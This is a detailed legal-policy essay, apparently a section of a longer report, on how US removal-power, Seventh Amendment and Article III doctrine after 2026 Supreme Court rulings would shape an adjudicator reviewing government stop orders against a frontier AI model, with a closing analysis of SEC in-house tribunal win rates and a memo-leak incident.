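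The justices rejected the claim by six votes to three, finding that the task force's members were inferior officers because the health secretary could dismiss them at will and block a recommendation before it took effect. Congress had written that the members should be independent and, as far as practicable, free from political pressure, but the majority did not read those words as protection from dismissal. Within two weeks, Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s department had postponed the task force's next meeting. To protect AI experts from dismissal after an unwelcome finding, Congress has to write that protection explicitly into law, and the courts have to uphold it.

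### Dismissal protection before 2026

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created a board in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies. The SEC appointed the board's members and could dismiss them only for serious failings. A Nevada accounting firm that the board had investigated challenged this arrangement in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010). The Supreme Court assumed that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause. It held, by five votes to four, that two layers of protection from dismissal left the president unable to hold anyone responsible for the board. The Court struck down the board members' protection but left the board in place. The same rule would apply to a similar board for AI auditors.

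The majority said in a footnote that its ruling did not address administrative law judges, noting that many of them decide cases and don't enforce the law or make policy. These judges also had two layers of protection from dismissal. An agency can dismiss one only if the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears federal employees' appeals, finds good cause, and the law also protected the MSPB's own members from dismissal. Appeals courts then disagreed about whether such protection was constitutional. The Ninth Circuit upheld it for Labor Department judges in 2021, but the Fifth Circuit found it unconstitutional for SEC judges in 2022.

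In February 2025 the Justice Department, which normally defends federal statutes, told Congress that it considered this double protection unconstitutional and would no longer defend it in court. If the Secretary fired an administrative law judge for ruling in favour of Harrier's developer, the judge would probably have to defend the protection against the government's own lawyers.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

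In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed him to dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these and told Slaughter and Bedoya that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court had upheld this protection for FTC commissioners in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), because it considered the commission's work partly legislative and partly judicial. It overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

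Roberts, writing for the majority, argued that the Constitution puts one president in charge so that voters know whom to blame. He concluded that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, who must be able to fire them at will. He relied on the text of Article II and on debates in the first Congress in 1789. Defenders of the agency head make much the same argument about accountability, and the Court has now made at-will removal a constitutional rule for the heads of most commissions.

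Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, replied that impartiality and stability are also constitutional values, and that presidents have other ways to influence a commission, such as choosing its chair and shaping its budget. The Constitution does not expressly mention the power to remove officers, and the dissenters would have left the balance to Congress and the president.

Roberts counted three of the FTC's activities as executive: writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in court. He noted that in its in-house cases the commission could order a company to comply, under threat of penalties, before any court was involved. An AI commission that issued a stop order and then ruled on the developer's objection would fall under this reasoning.

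The rule is less clear for a body that only decides cases. The Court had protected one such body in *Wiener v. United States* (1958), after President Eisenhower fired a member of the War Claims Commission, which compensated Americans imprisoned or interned by the enemy during the Second World War. In *Slaughter*, Roberts described that commission as "a solely adjudicatory body" with a limited category of claims, and remarked that the constitutional analysis in *Wiener* took up a single paragraph. He did not say that he was overruling *Wiener*, and he wrote that an agency exercising no executive power need not come under the president's removal power.

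That description would give a lawyer for an AI tribunal only a weak argument. *Wiener* rested on *Humphrey's Executor*, which is no longer good law. The War Claims Commission paid out compensation, whereas an AI tribunal would decide whether a company could sell its product. Roberts wrote that when an agency executes a law against private parties, it uses executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it".

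Cathy Harris, a fired member of the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), asked the Supreme Court whether Congress may protect members of a purely "adjudicatory body" that makes no policy from removal, according to Mealey's' *Removed MSPB Member Seeks U.S. High Court Review Of 'Adjudicatory Body' Removals* (2026). The Court declined to hear her case the day after it decided *Slaughter*, as Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reported. The refusal sets no precedent, but it left in place a December 2025 D.C. Circuit ruling that the president could fire members of the MSPB and the National Labor Relations Board without cause, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). That ruling would bind the trial court that the July FRONTIER Act designates for challenges to stop orders.

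The majority expressly left open whether its ruling applies to judges on courts outside Article III, such as the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims, because neither side had argued the point. Justice Clarence Thomas joined the rest of the opinion but not the part containing these reservations. Sotomayor asked why such judges should be different, since the Court treats adjudication within the executive branch as an exercise of executive power. In a footnote, Roberts distinguished local judges in the District of Columbia and the territories because they exercise the judicial power of those places, but that reasoning would not apply to a national AI court.

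### Inferior officers after the ruling

*Slaughter* concerned the heads of an agency, but most designs for an AI tribunal would use inferior officers. The Supreme Court held in 1886 and 1988 that Congress may limit the dismissal of some inferior officers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the new ruling may have called those precedents into question, which could affect administrative law judges and the civil service. The dissenters noted that the government's lawyer had not denied that the government's reasoning extended to inferior officers. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor quoted in the ABA Journal, called the majority's language on firing subordinates "extraordinarily broad".

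The ruling could also help administrative law judges. If the president can fire the Secretary and the members of the MSPB at will, the judges have only one layer of protection from removal, and *Free Enterprise Fund* rejected two layers. A court that still accepted the precedents from 1886 and 1988 could therefore uphold the judges' protection.

The next answer may come from a case about immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department and decide whether people may stay in the country. Two of them, Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, were fired and appealed. In March 2026 the MSPB accepted the government's argument that the attorney general can fire such officers without restriction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026). The full Federal Circuit agreed to hear their appeal. The Association of Administrative Law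 Judges (2026) filed a brief supporting them in July, and the court was expected to consider the case in the fall, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power* (2026). Their position is close to that of a protected hearing officer at Commerce, because immigration judges also rule on cases that their own part of the government brings.

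Congress also has to plan for losing such a case. In *Free Enterprise Fund* and later decisions, the justices struck out the unlawful protection from dismissal and kept the rest of the statute. An AI tribunal that Congress designed to be independent could therefore keep all its powers while the president gained the right to fire its members. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority in *Slaughter*, worried about this result. He doubted that Congress would have given independent agencies so much power to judge disputes if it had known that presidents would control them, and argued that courts should take back many of those cases. Lawmakers who share his worry could add a fallback to the AI statute that sends disputes straight to a federal judge if a court strikes down the members' protection.

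### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, keep her job during her lawsuit. President Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 over an allegation of mortgage fraud. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court found, by five votes to four, that she was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. It also held that Congress may protect the Federal Reserve's governors from dismissal without cause.

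Roberts again wrote for the majority and relied mainly on history. The First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, operated largely outside presidential control, and he regarded the Federal Reserve as their successor. Brookings notes that he confirmed the exception "without very extensive reasoning". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined him in *Slaughter*, dissented and saw "serious tension" between the two decisions.

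Roberts based the exception on the banks' history, so it may not cover an AI panel, even if decisions about dangerous AI need as much protection from politics as interest rates do. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the justices might look for a similar precedent from the founding era before protecting other officials, and no early Congress created a body to decide which products were too dangerous to sell. Lawmakers also couldn't safely put an AI panel inside the Federal Reserve, because the majority declined to endorse giving the Fed new regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy.

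*Cook* would still help an adjudicator of AI disputes whose protection from dismissal was valid. If Congress gave the adjudicator a fixed term and allowed dismissal only for cause, the government would ordinarily have to explain its charges and hear a reply before dismissing the adjudicator. A court could also order the government to keep the adjudicator in office during a lawsuit.

### Five designs for an AI adjudicator

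Suppose an adjudicator rules that the evidence does not justify stopping Harrier, but the Secretary and the president disagree. The table compares what they could do under five designs.

| Design | Who appoints | Protection from dismissal | What the administration could do about the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing officer, as in the July FRONTIER Act | The Secretary | None in the bill | The Secretary makes the final determination and can keep the order |
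| Administrative law judge at Commerce | The Secretary, under *Lucia* | Good cause required by statute, but the Justice Department will not defend it | The Secretary can reverse the judge |
| Expert panel under head review | The Secretary | Possible if Congress writes it in; untested since *Slaughter* | The Secretary can reverse the panel, as *Arthrex* requires |
| Separate commission | The president, with the Senate's consent | Probably none that courts would enforce | The ruling stands unless a court overturns it, but the president can replace the members before the next case |
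| Specialised court | The president, with the Senate's consent | Life tenure under Article III; an open question for other courts | The government has to appeal |

Using a hearing officer is the legally safest design but the weakest check on the Secretary. An administrative law judge follows formal procedures, and a statute still limits the judge's dismissal, but opponents can challenge the judge's powers as well as the judge's position. In April 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to review whether Labor Department judges may enforce the rules of a farm-worker visa program, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Justices to Review DOL Agency Judges' Power Over Work Visas* (2026).

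An expert panel whose decisions the Secretary of Commerce can review probably has the best chance of keeping some protection from dismissal while remaining inside Commerce. Its members would be inferior officers with one kind of work. The Secretary, whom the president can fire, would supervise them and could reverse their decisions. These features address the majority's main concern in *Arthrex*. Protection from dismissal would let the members be frank about the evidence, but they could not make the Secretary release Harrier.

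A separate commission, by contrast, could overrule the Secretary, but its members would know that the president could fire them. The workplace safety commission fits the description in *Wiener* better than most agencies because it only decides cases, so a test case might still produce an exception for its members. Lawmakers designing an AI commission now would be unwise to count on such an exception.

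Congress could make interference politically riskier without limiting the president's power to dismiss members. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules and supermajority votes, which could require at least one member from the other party to agree. But a president can fire that member, and the FTC has only two commissioners left. A quorum rule would then stop the commission from ruling.

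Several other safeguards look secure. The Supreme Court has never questioned the general procedural rules that Congress sets for agencies, so a statute could still ban private contact between adjudicators and prosecutors, assign cases at random and require published reasons. Engineers on the tribunal's staff would be more exposed to dismissal. Gorsuch noted that the government had moved tens of thousands of additional federal positions into a category without the usual civil service protection, on the ground that they influence policy.

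A specialised court offers the most protection, but only if its judges have life tenure or the Supreme Court accepts something less. Tax Court judges serve 15-year terms, and the president can remove them for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Judges of the Court of Federal Claims also serve 15 years, but only the judges of the Federal Circuit can remove them. Since the majority in *Slaughter* reserved judgement on both courts, Congress would take a constitutional risk by copying either for AI. It could avoid that risk by assigning sitting federal judges to the new court, as it did for the court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance.

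## When a jury or a court is required

Even an adjudicator protected from dismissal may not decide every dispute. Article III gives the judicial power to the federal courts, so Congress cannot hand an agency a dispute that belongs in court. The Seventh Amendment adds a right to a jury in "Suits at common law" worth more than twenty dollars. Under current law, the Secretary of Commerce could probably order Harrier off the market without a jury or a judge's prior approval, though a 2026 appeals court decision makes this less certain than it used to be. To fine the developer for ignoring the order, the government would have to go to court, where the developer could demand a jury.

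### The test for a jury

When the states ratified the Seventh Amendment in 1791, courts of law used juries and mostly awarded money. Courts of equity had no juries and gave other remedies, such as the injunction, which orders someone to do something or to stop. To decide whether a modern claim requires a jury, judges still ask whether it resembles one that a court of law would have heard, and whether such a court would have given the remedy sought. The remedy matters more. A fine meant to punish is a legal remedy and favors a jury, while an injunction weighs against one.

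Some claims that pass this test still need no jury because they involve "public rights", matters that Congress and the president could historically settle without the courts. *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), a Congressional Research Service legal note on the case of that name, lists revenue collection, foreign commerce, immigration, tribal relations, public lands, public benefits and patents. The Supreme Court has never fully defined the exception, and most disputes are about how far it extends beyond that list.

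The Supreme Court applied the public rights exception most broadly in *Atlas Roofing v. OSHRC* (1977). The Labor Department had cited two employers after workers died, one over an unsupported trench and the other over a loose cover on a roof opening. The employers objected that the workplace safety commission could fine them without a jury. The Court unanimously rejected the objection, reasoning that when Congress creates new public rights by statute, it may let an agency decide disputes about them.

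*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) limited agencies' power to impose fines without a jury. The SEC had fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, and his firm $300,000 in an in-house proceeding for misleading investors. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that he was entitled to a jury because the fine was a punishment and the securities rules closely resembled the old claim of fraud. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished the workplace rules in *Atlas Roofing*, which were not drawn from the common law and resembled a detailed building code. He sharply criticised *Atlas Roofing*, but the Court did not overrule it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling might call into question more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose fines.

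### Fines that nobody has to pay yet

The Supreme Court ruled on agency fines again on 4 June 2026, in *FCC v. AT&T*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had found that AT&T and Verizon failed to protect customers' phone location records, and had assessed penalties of about $57 million and $47 million. Both companies paid, then argued that they should have had a jury. Eight justices rejected that argument.

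Roberts, writing for them, reasoned that the companies had never been obliged to pay. A company can ignore an FCC penalty order of this kind without owing interest or a further fine, and the commission may not hold the unpaid order against it. To collect, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and win a trial in which, Roberts wrote, "it is as if the Commission never found any facts at all". Jarkesy's fine was different because the SEC could take it directly from his wages or tax refund.

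Congress could use a system like the FCC's for minor breaches of an AI law, such as a late safety report. The Congressional Research Service warns that, under such a system, the Justice Department may decline to sue even after an agency has found a violation. It also sees some support in the ruling for instead letting the accused company choose between the agency and a court. A developer that wanted a quick decision from specialists could then waive its right to a jury.

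Neither design helps with the stop order itself. If Harrier's developer could ignore the order until the end of a trial, the model would be on sale in the meantime. A stop order has to bind at once, so the government cannot defend it, as it could the FCC's penalties, on the ground that the company need not comply until after a trial.

A different defence is that the order demands no money. The phone companies had argued that a jury right can exist "even where no money is at stake", because an FCC finding damages a company's reputation. Roberts found this hard to reconcile with the Seventh Amendment, which applies only to disputes over more than twenty dollars. A developer could reply that Harrier's lost sales are worth far more than that, but many injunctions also cause large losses, and judges have always granted them without juries.

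Justice Clarence Thomas, the only dissenter, accepted the majority's reading of the Seventh Amendment but thought the companies had paid by mistake and deserved relief. He also wrote that a government seeking to deprive someone of property "must go through an Article III court", according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026). A developer could cite that sentence to challenge a stop order, since a trained model is valuable property and the order would prevent its owner from selling it.

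### An order to stop, struck down

The Fifth Circuit has already thrown out an agency order that involved no fine, the FTC's order against Intuit. Intuit advertised its TurboTax software as free, although most taxpayers do not qualify for the free edition. The FTC asked a federal court for an injunction against the advertisements, lost, and then brought the case before its own administrative law judge. The judge ruled against Intuit, and three commissioners agreed. Their cease-and-desist order restricted for 20 years how Intuit could advertise anything as free.

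In March 2026 the court vacated the order. Judge Edith Jones (2026), in *Intuit v. Federal Trade Commission*, relied on Article III rather than the jury right, which Intuit had not claimed. This makes the decision important for AI because the Seventh Amendment jury right covers claims at law but not in equity, while Article III covers both. On Jones's reasoning, a claim of the kind that courts of law or equity used to hear concerns private rights, so an agency cannot decide it even when the only remedy is an order to stop.

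She then compared false advertising with the old claims of fraud and deceit. All three require a false statement about something important. The FTC does not have to prove that the advertiser meant to deceive or that anyone lost money, but the SEC had similar advantages in Jarkesy's case, and the Supreme Court still found its claims close enough to fraud. Jones also found the cease-and-desist order to be much like an injunction, the traditional remedy in equity. She was not persuaded by the FTC's argument that it acts for the public, or by its 110 years of deciding such cases.

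Jones limited her ruling to deceptive advertising. The Department of Justice (2026) told the Speaker of the House in June that it would not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, partly because the ruling was narrow. It added that nobody in the case had fully developed the arguments about how fines differ from orders to stop. Government lawyers therefore remain free to make those arguments in an AI case.

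Sidley's *Fifth Circuit Holds U.S. FTC's In-House Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claim Unconstitutional* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reads the decision more broadly, as taking a strict view of public rights that applies even to claims only broadly similar to old ones. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Corporate Accountability*, which sides with the FTC, objects that the lawmakers who debated the original FTC Act saw cease-and-desist orders as different from orders affecting vested private rights, because the former concerned only future conduct. A stop order on Harrier also concerns future conduct, though Harrier's developer would say the order destroys the value of something already built.

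### Whether the reasoning reaches a stop order on a model

Half of Jones's argument applies easily to a stop order. If ordering Intuit to change its advertisements is like an injunction, ordering a developer not to release a model certainly is.

The other half requires an old claim that resembles the government's case against Harrier, and public nuisance is the best candidate. Governments have long asked judges to stop activities that endanger the public. In 1907, for example, the Supreme Court held that Georgia could have an injunction against two copper companies whose fumes were damaging its forests. A developer's lawyers would say that the Secretary is making the same kind of claim about Harrier and should therefore make it to a judge. They could add that the July FRONTIER Act uses words from the old law, since it refers to "foreseeable" harm and lists murder, assault, extortion and theft.

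The government has good answers. Georgia's forests were already being damaged, whereas the Secretary would be acting on a forecast about a new kind of product. The listed crimes are things a model might do, and the developer is not accused of any of them. The government could also point out that claims over unsafe workplaces resembled old negligence claims, yet *Atlas Roofing* let an agency decide them because Congress had written a new kind of rule.

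That last answer would be stronger if Commerce had published technical standards, such as how often a filter may fail under a specified attack, because the rules would then resemble the building code that Roberts described. The government's case would be weaker if the Secretary applied only the general phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" case by case. Requiring publication of methods under Section 8 would therefore help the government in court and be fair to developers.

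Jones also stressed that Congress had let the FTC bring deceptive-advertising claims in court, which made it harder to call those claims a new kind. Under Section 8, by contrast, the attorney general can sue to enforce a stop order but not to obtain one. That supports the argument that the Secretary may decide alone.

If Harrier's developer won this argument, Commerce might have to persuade the judge that its forecast for Harrier was right, instead of only having substantial evidence for it. Jones noted that the FTC might likewise have to prove its case in court by a preponderance of the evidence.

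Most courts would probably not go that far now. *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) finds that many courts have resisted expanding *Jarkesy*, and that the boldest rulings have come mainly from the Fifth Circuit and federal trial courts in Texas. Its author is a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief supporting the FCC. The FRONTIER Act would send ordinary challenges to courts in Washington, D.C., where *Intuit* is not binding.

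Congress and the president could also choose tools that are less open to this legal challenge. Jones listed government permits among the matters that agencies may decide, so the licensing system in Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act should be safer than a power to stop a model already on sale. Foreign commerce is also on the traditional list of such matters, so export controls like those in the June letter to Anthropic have the best protection, although they give a developer fewer procedural rights than any of the main bills.

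The Supreme Court may soon change when a jury or court is required. On 10 November it heard *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards*, the farm-worker visa case, and the justices seemed divided, according to NPR's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026). The government claims that the case involves a public right because the rules concern immigration. In *Reply Brief for the Petitioners*, Solicitor General John Sauer (2026) argues that the nature of the remedy does not settle whether a public right is involved. If the Court agrees, its ruling would help agencies that collect money but weaken any claim that a stop order concerns a public right simply because it isn't a fine. The government would then need another reason to place dangerous AI within the public-rights exception.

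### Fines for breaking a stop order

The U.S. House's July text of the FRONTIER Act sets fines of up to $10 million for each violation of a stop order and counts each day as a separate violation. If Harrier's developer kept selling the model throughout a 45-day provisional order, it could owe up to $450 million. If it sold the model for 90 days under a final order, it could owe up to $900 million. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

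The Secretary could not collect these fines, so the attorney general would have to sue in the federal district court in Washington. The developer could demand a jury there, even though the bill doesn't mention one. *Tull v. United States* (1987) makes this fairly clear. The government sued a property developer for filling in wetlands without a permit, and asked for both fines and an injunction. The Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury on whether he had broken the law, although the judge could set the amount of the fines.

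Without a jury, a judge could still order the developer to comply. In practice the government would ask for that order first, because a court can issue it within days and it stops the release. The jury trial over money would come later.

Congress might try to avoid juries by making developers hand over their profits instead. On the day it decided the FCC case, the Supreme Court unanimously treated the surrender of illegal gains as an equitable remedy, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026). But a developer that published Harrier's weights for free might have no profits to surrender.

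The FRONTIER Act provides a court and a jury, as *Jarkesy* requires. But it bars the court from reexamining the validity of a final order in an enforcement case. The jury therefore could not decide that Harrier had been safe all along, though it could decide whether the developer had kept serving customers after the order, or whether a newer model was trained largely on Harrier's outputs and so fell under the same order.

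A developer would contrast this with the FCC trials, in which the government has to prove everything again. In both *Jarkesy* and *FCC v. AT&T*, Roberts objected to an agency having the last word on the facts that create a duty to pay. The developer would say that the danger Harrier poses is one of those facts, and that the jury never gets to consider it.

The government would answer that the fine punishes disobedience, and that the jury decides every fact about the disobedience. Older cases support this. The government once sought fines from the makers of Geritol, a tonic, for television advertisements that allegedly broke an FTC order. A federal appeals court held in 1974 that the makers were entitled to a jury on whether the advertisements broke the order, but not to a new trial on whether the FTC should have issued it.

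*Yakus v. United States* (1944) goes further, because the defendants faced prison. Wartime law let a federal official cap prices. Anyone who thought a cap unlawful had 60 days to protest to the official, and could then go to a special court. Albert Yakus, who sold beef above the maximum price, had not protested, and the trial judge refused to consider whether the cap was valid. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. It reasoned that the jury had decided whether he wilfully disobeyed the regulation, which was the crime Congress had defined, and that he had been given a fair chance to challenge the cap elsewhere.

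Yakus broke a general price rule during a world war, while a stop order would single out one company. But Yakus had passed up a chance to challenge the rule, and a developer under a final order would also have a chance to challenge its order, by suing in Washington at once without breaking it. Courts would therefore probably uphold the bar on contesting the order's validity later.

*McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) does not change this. A chiropractic practice sued over unwanted faxes, and the lower courts thought they had to accept the FCC's view that the law did not cover faxes received through online services. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that a trial court hearing an enforcement case must normally interpret the statute for itself, even if Congress has sent direct challenges to another court. But Congress can override that default by expressly barring parties from disputing the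 agency's position in enforcement cases, as it did in Yakus's time and as the FRONTIER Act would. *McLaughlin* would still matter for questions that the bar does not cover, such as what it means to train a model "in substantial part" on another's outputs.

### Orders that no court has reviewed

Provisional orders are much more vulnerable, because ordinary court review has to wait for a final order. If the Secretary never issued a final order, no court would decide whether the provisional one was justified. The attorney general could still seek fines from a developer that disobeyed the provisional order and prosecute the people responsible.

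The Supreme Court has allowed the government to act first in an emergency and hear objections afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law under which inspectors could shut down dangerous mining operations immediately. The law gave mine operators a prompt hearing and then access to a court. Section 8 also gives the developer a hearing, but it might never give the developer access to a court.

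Two older lines of cases make this harder to defend. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court refused to let a state enforce railroad rates with penalties so heavy that no company would dare to challenge the rates in court. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), which concerned deportation orders, it held that the government cannot convict someone based on an agency's order if the person never had a meaningful chance to have a court review it. A developer facing penalties of $10 million a day and ten years in prison would cite both.

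Congress could remove most of the risk with a small change, letting a defendant accused of breaking a provisional order argue that the order was unlawful when the Secretary issued it. Few developers would bet $450 million on that argument, so the order would still deter them. Or Congress could let a judge review a provisional order within a week or two, which would also give a developer an alternative to the kind of settlement Anthropic made while its models were offline.

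### Suing over the structure before the case is over

A developer with a constitutional objection to the whole process could sue without waiting for a final order. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, sued in 2020 to stop an in-house FTC case over its purchase of a competitor. It argued that the FTC's judges had too much protection from dismissal, and that the commission should not act as both prosecutor and judge. Lower courts told it to finish the FTC case first. In *Axon v. FTC* (2023), all nine justices agreed that it could sue immediately, because a later appeal could not undo the harm of going through an unlawful proceeding.

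The justices decided only when Axon could raise these arguments, not whether they were right. *Axon* also covers only objections to the agency's structure, so Harrier's developer could use it to argue that Article III bars the Secretary from deciding this kind of dispute, but not that testers had miscounted the filter's failures.

The FRONTIER Act follows *Axon* by preserving federal courts' power to hear claims that Section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution, even while a provisional order is in force. Because that exception overrides the rule sending cases to Washington, a developer based in Texas could arguably bring such a claim there, where *Intuit* is binding. It is less clear whether a Texas judge could suspend the stop order in the meantime, since the bill reserves that power to the Washington court.

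If such a claim succeeded, the government could have no way to stop a dangerous model until Congress acted. Section 8 contains no procedure for asking a judge to issue a stop order, and it bars officials from acting on the same ground under most other laws. A court might strike down the Secretary's power but leave that bar in place. The drafters could prevent this by adding that, if the Secretary loses the power to issue stop orders, the attorney general may ask the federal court in Washington for the same order on the same grounds.

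## Whether in-house tribunals and agency heads judge fairly

If the courts let a Secretary decide the Harrier dispute in-house, the developer will want to know how in-house decision-makers have treated other companies. The agencies researchers have studied most closely are the SEC, which polices the financial markets, and the FTC, which polices competition and advertising. The Patent and Trademark Office has a tribunal that decides whether granted patents should stand, and the office's directors have tried several ways to control the results.

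### The SEC's 90 percent

Before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC had to sue people outside the regulated securities industry in federal court to fine them. The Act let it seek fines from almost anyone before its own administrative law judges. Its staff could then choose the forum for most cases, and defence lawyers suspected them of choosing the one more likely to rule for the SEC.

The Wall Street Journal seemed to confirm this in May 2015. It found that the SEC won 90% of cases before its own judges between October 2010 and March 2015, but only 69% in federal court, according to Government Executive's *The SEC's 'Home Court' Advantage* (2015). The Journal also found that when cases went on to the commissioners, they ruled for their own agency 95% of the time, according to InvestmentNews' opinion piece *SEC in-house justice system stacks the deck*. When the Journal later extended its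 count to September 2015, the gap narrowed to 86% against 70%, according to ABI's *Fairness of SEC Judges Is in Spotlight*.

Particular judges also faced accusations. One of them, Cameron Elliot, had found all 28 defendants in his contested cases liable on at least some charges, Compliance Week noted. Lillian McEwen, a former SEC judge, told the Journal that the chief judge had questioned her loyalty to the agency. The SEC's inspector general investigated and reported in January 2016 that it had found no evidence to substantiate the allegations of bias, according to the law firm Burr.

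Elliot's streak is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the SEC deserved to win 90% of its cases, a fair judge would rule for it 28 times in a row about 5% of the time. The SEC had five judges, and if each had heard 28 unrelated cases, the chance of at least one such streak would have been nearly one in four.

Velikonja (2017), in *Are the SEC's Administrative Law Judges Biased?*, redid the comparison of the SEC's win rates in court and in-house, using the enforcement actions it filed in fiscal years 2007 to 2015 against 10,967 defendants. She excluded cases with no fair counterpart in the other forum, such as follow-on actions against people who had already lost once. Among the remaining contested cases that were decided, the SEC won 87.5% in court and 89.6% in-house, a gap small enough that chance could easily explain it.

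She could reproduce the Journal's figures only by counting trials and dismissals and leaving out summary judgments, in which a judge rules without a trial because the key facts are not in dispute. The SEC had won 344 of its 357 summary judgments in court, while its own judges had issued only seven summary judgments. Leaving out summary judgments removes most of the SEC's court wins but barely changes its in-house record.

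The two forums also heard different cases. The SEC lost more than 40% of its contested insider-trading cases and almost 30% of its accounting-fraud cases, but under 10% of the others, and it took nearly all the insider-trading cases to court. Its odds of winning were more than five times better against a firm than against an individual, and it sued individuals in court more often. Once Velikonja controlled for these differences, the forum had no significant effect on who won a decided case.

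One of her results does support the critics. The SEC sometimes drops a case, apparently because it expects to lose, and nearly all the cases it dropped for this reason were in court. If they count as defeats, its success rate is 80% in court and 89% in-house, a statistically significant gap. However, she had no information on why the SEC dropped about 20 of them, and when she left those out, the effect of the forum was no longer significant.

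In a later post, *What is Lucia About?*, Velikonja reported that the choice of forum had a significant effect in only 3 of 33 versions of the analysis. Zaring told the Supreme Court in *Amicus Brief of David Zaring* (2018) that his own count also showed defendants doing no better before federal judges.

### Why a win rate cannot settle the question

Velikonja concluded that win rates could not show whether the SEC's judges were fair, because the SEC decides which cases to bring, which to settle and where to file the rest.

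An invented example shows how misleading a comparison of win rates can be. An agency brings 200 cases, of which 100 are simple (a broker kept no records) and 100 are hard (an executive denies trading on a tip). Every judge is perfectly fair, and the agency deserves to win 95% of the simple cases and 60% of the hard ones. It sends 80 simple and 20 hard cases to its own judges and the rest to court. It will then win 88% of its cases in-house and 67% in court, which is almost the same gap the Journal reported.

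Case selection can also hide a tribunal's bias. If the agency sends its weakest cases to its own judges, as the Journal suspected, fair judges should rule against it more often than the courts do, so equal win rates would suggest bias. Velikonja makes this point and adds that nobody outside the SEC can tell how strong its staff thought each case was.

Settlement distorts the figures further. Defendants settled 78% of the cases in Velikonja's data that had ended by September 2016. The SEC's enforcement director had said publicly that one defendant settled after the agency threatened in-house proceedings. People who expect an unfair hearing have more reason to settle, so those who fight on will tend to have unusually good defences. The agency could therefore have an ordinary win rate even if the tribunal were biased.

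If an AI regulator won every in-house hearing, its record would therefore be weak evidence of whether the hearings were fair. The Secretary might have stopped only plainly dangerous models, or the hearing officers might have been afraid to disagree.

### How the SEC's commissioners used their power over the judges

The SEC's commissioners authorise cases and, if either side appeals, review the judge's decision afresh. They can raise or cut the penalty or reverse the result (Grundfest 2016, *Fair or Foul*). Velikonja traced 56 such appeals. The commissioners left 29 decisions unchanged, reduced the sanctions in 17 (dismissing charges in three of these) and increased them in 10. In four of those 10, they sanctioned a defendant the judge had cleared.

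The commissioners changed nearly half the decisions that reached them, more often to the defendant's benefit. This is compatible with the Journal's 95%, because commissioners who halve a fine have still ruled for their own agency. It suggests that they read the files and were willing to correct their staff on the size of a penalty, but seldom concluded that the agency should never have brought the case. The developer of a frontier model would care almost entirely about whether the case should have been brought. A shorter stop order would help, but not much if a competitor launched in the meantime.

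A group of lawyers in the general counsel's office helps the commissioners with these appeals, and these lawyers may not discuss a case with the staff prosecuting it. In its *Commission Statement Relating to Certain Administrative Adjudications* (April 2022), the SEC admitted that this separation had broken down. Its databases had not been set up to keep out the enforcement division's clerical staff, who collected the lawyers' confidential memos to the commissioners along with other documents. They often uploaded the memos to a system open to the whole division. In George Jarkesy's case, which later reached the Supreme Court, one of the memos dealt with the commissioners' final opinion.

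The review team interviewed more than 250 people and analysed over 25 million rows of access logs. According to SEC (2023), clerical staff had opened memos about 28 other pending cases, and more general memos that related to another 61. The team found no evidence that anyone prosecuting those 28 cases had read a memo about the case before the commissioners acted on it. The team's members worked for the SEC and reported to the general counsel, whose office had written the memos, although an outside consulting firm helped with the forensic work.

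The commissioners nonetheless dismissed the proceedings against 42 people and firms "as a matter of discretion" (Cosgrove, 2023, *Commission dismisses 42 cases linked to improper breach*). They also lifted professional bars on 48 individuals (Morgan and Zaccaro, 2023, *42 Dropped Cases, 48 Lifted Bars, One Big 'Disaster'*). The dismissals don't prove that anyone cheated, but they show that a leak can do harm even when it changes no decision, since some of the 42 whose cases were dropped had presumably broken the law.

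An AI regulator would be more exposed to this kind of accident. An adjudicator's memo on Harrier might discuss which of the government's tests looked weakest, or describe the one attack that beat the filter. A rule against private contact would not protect that memo if both teams shared a file server. The SEC had such a rule and still needed access logs to work out what had happened.

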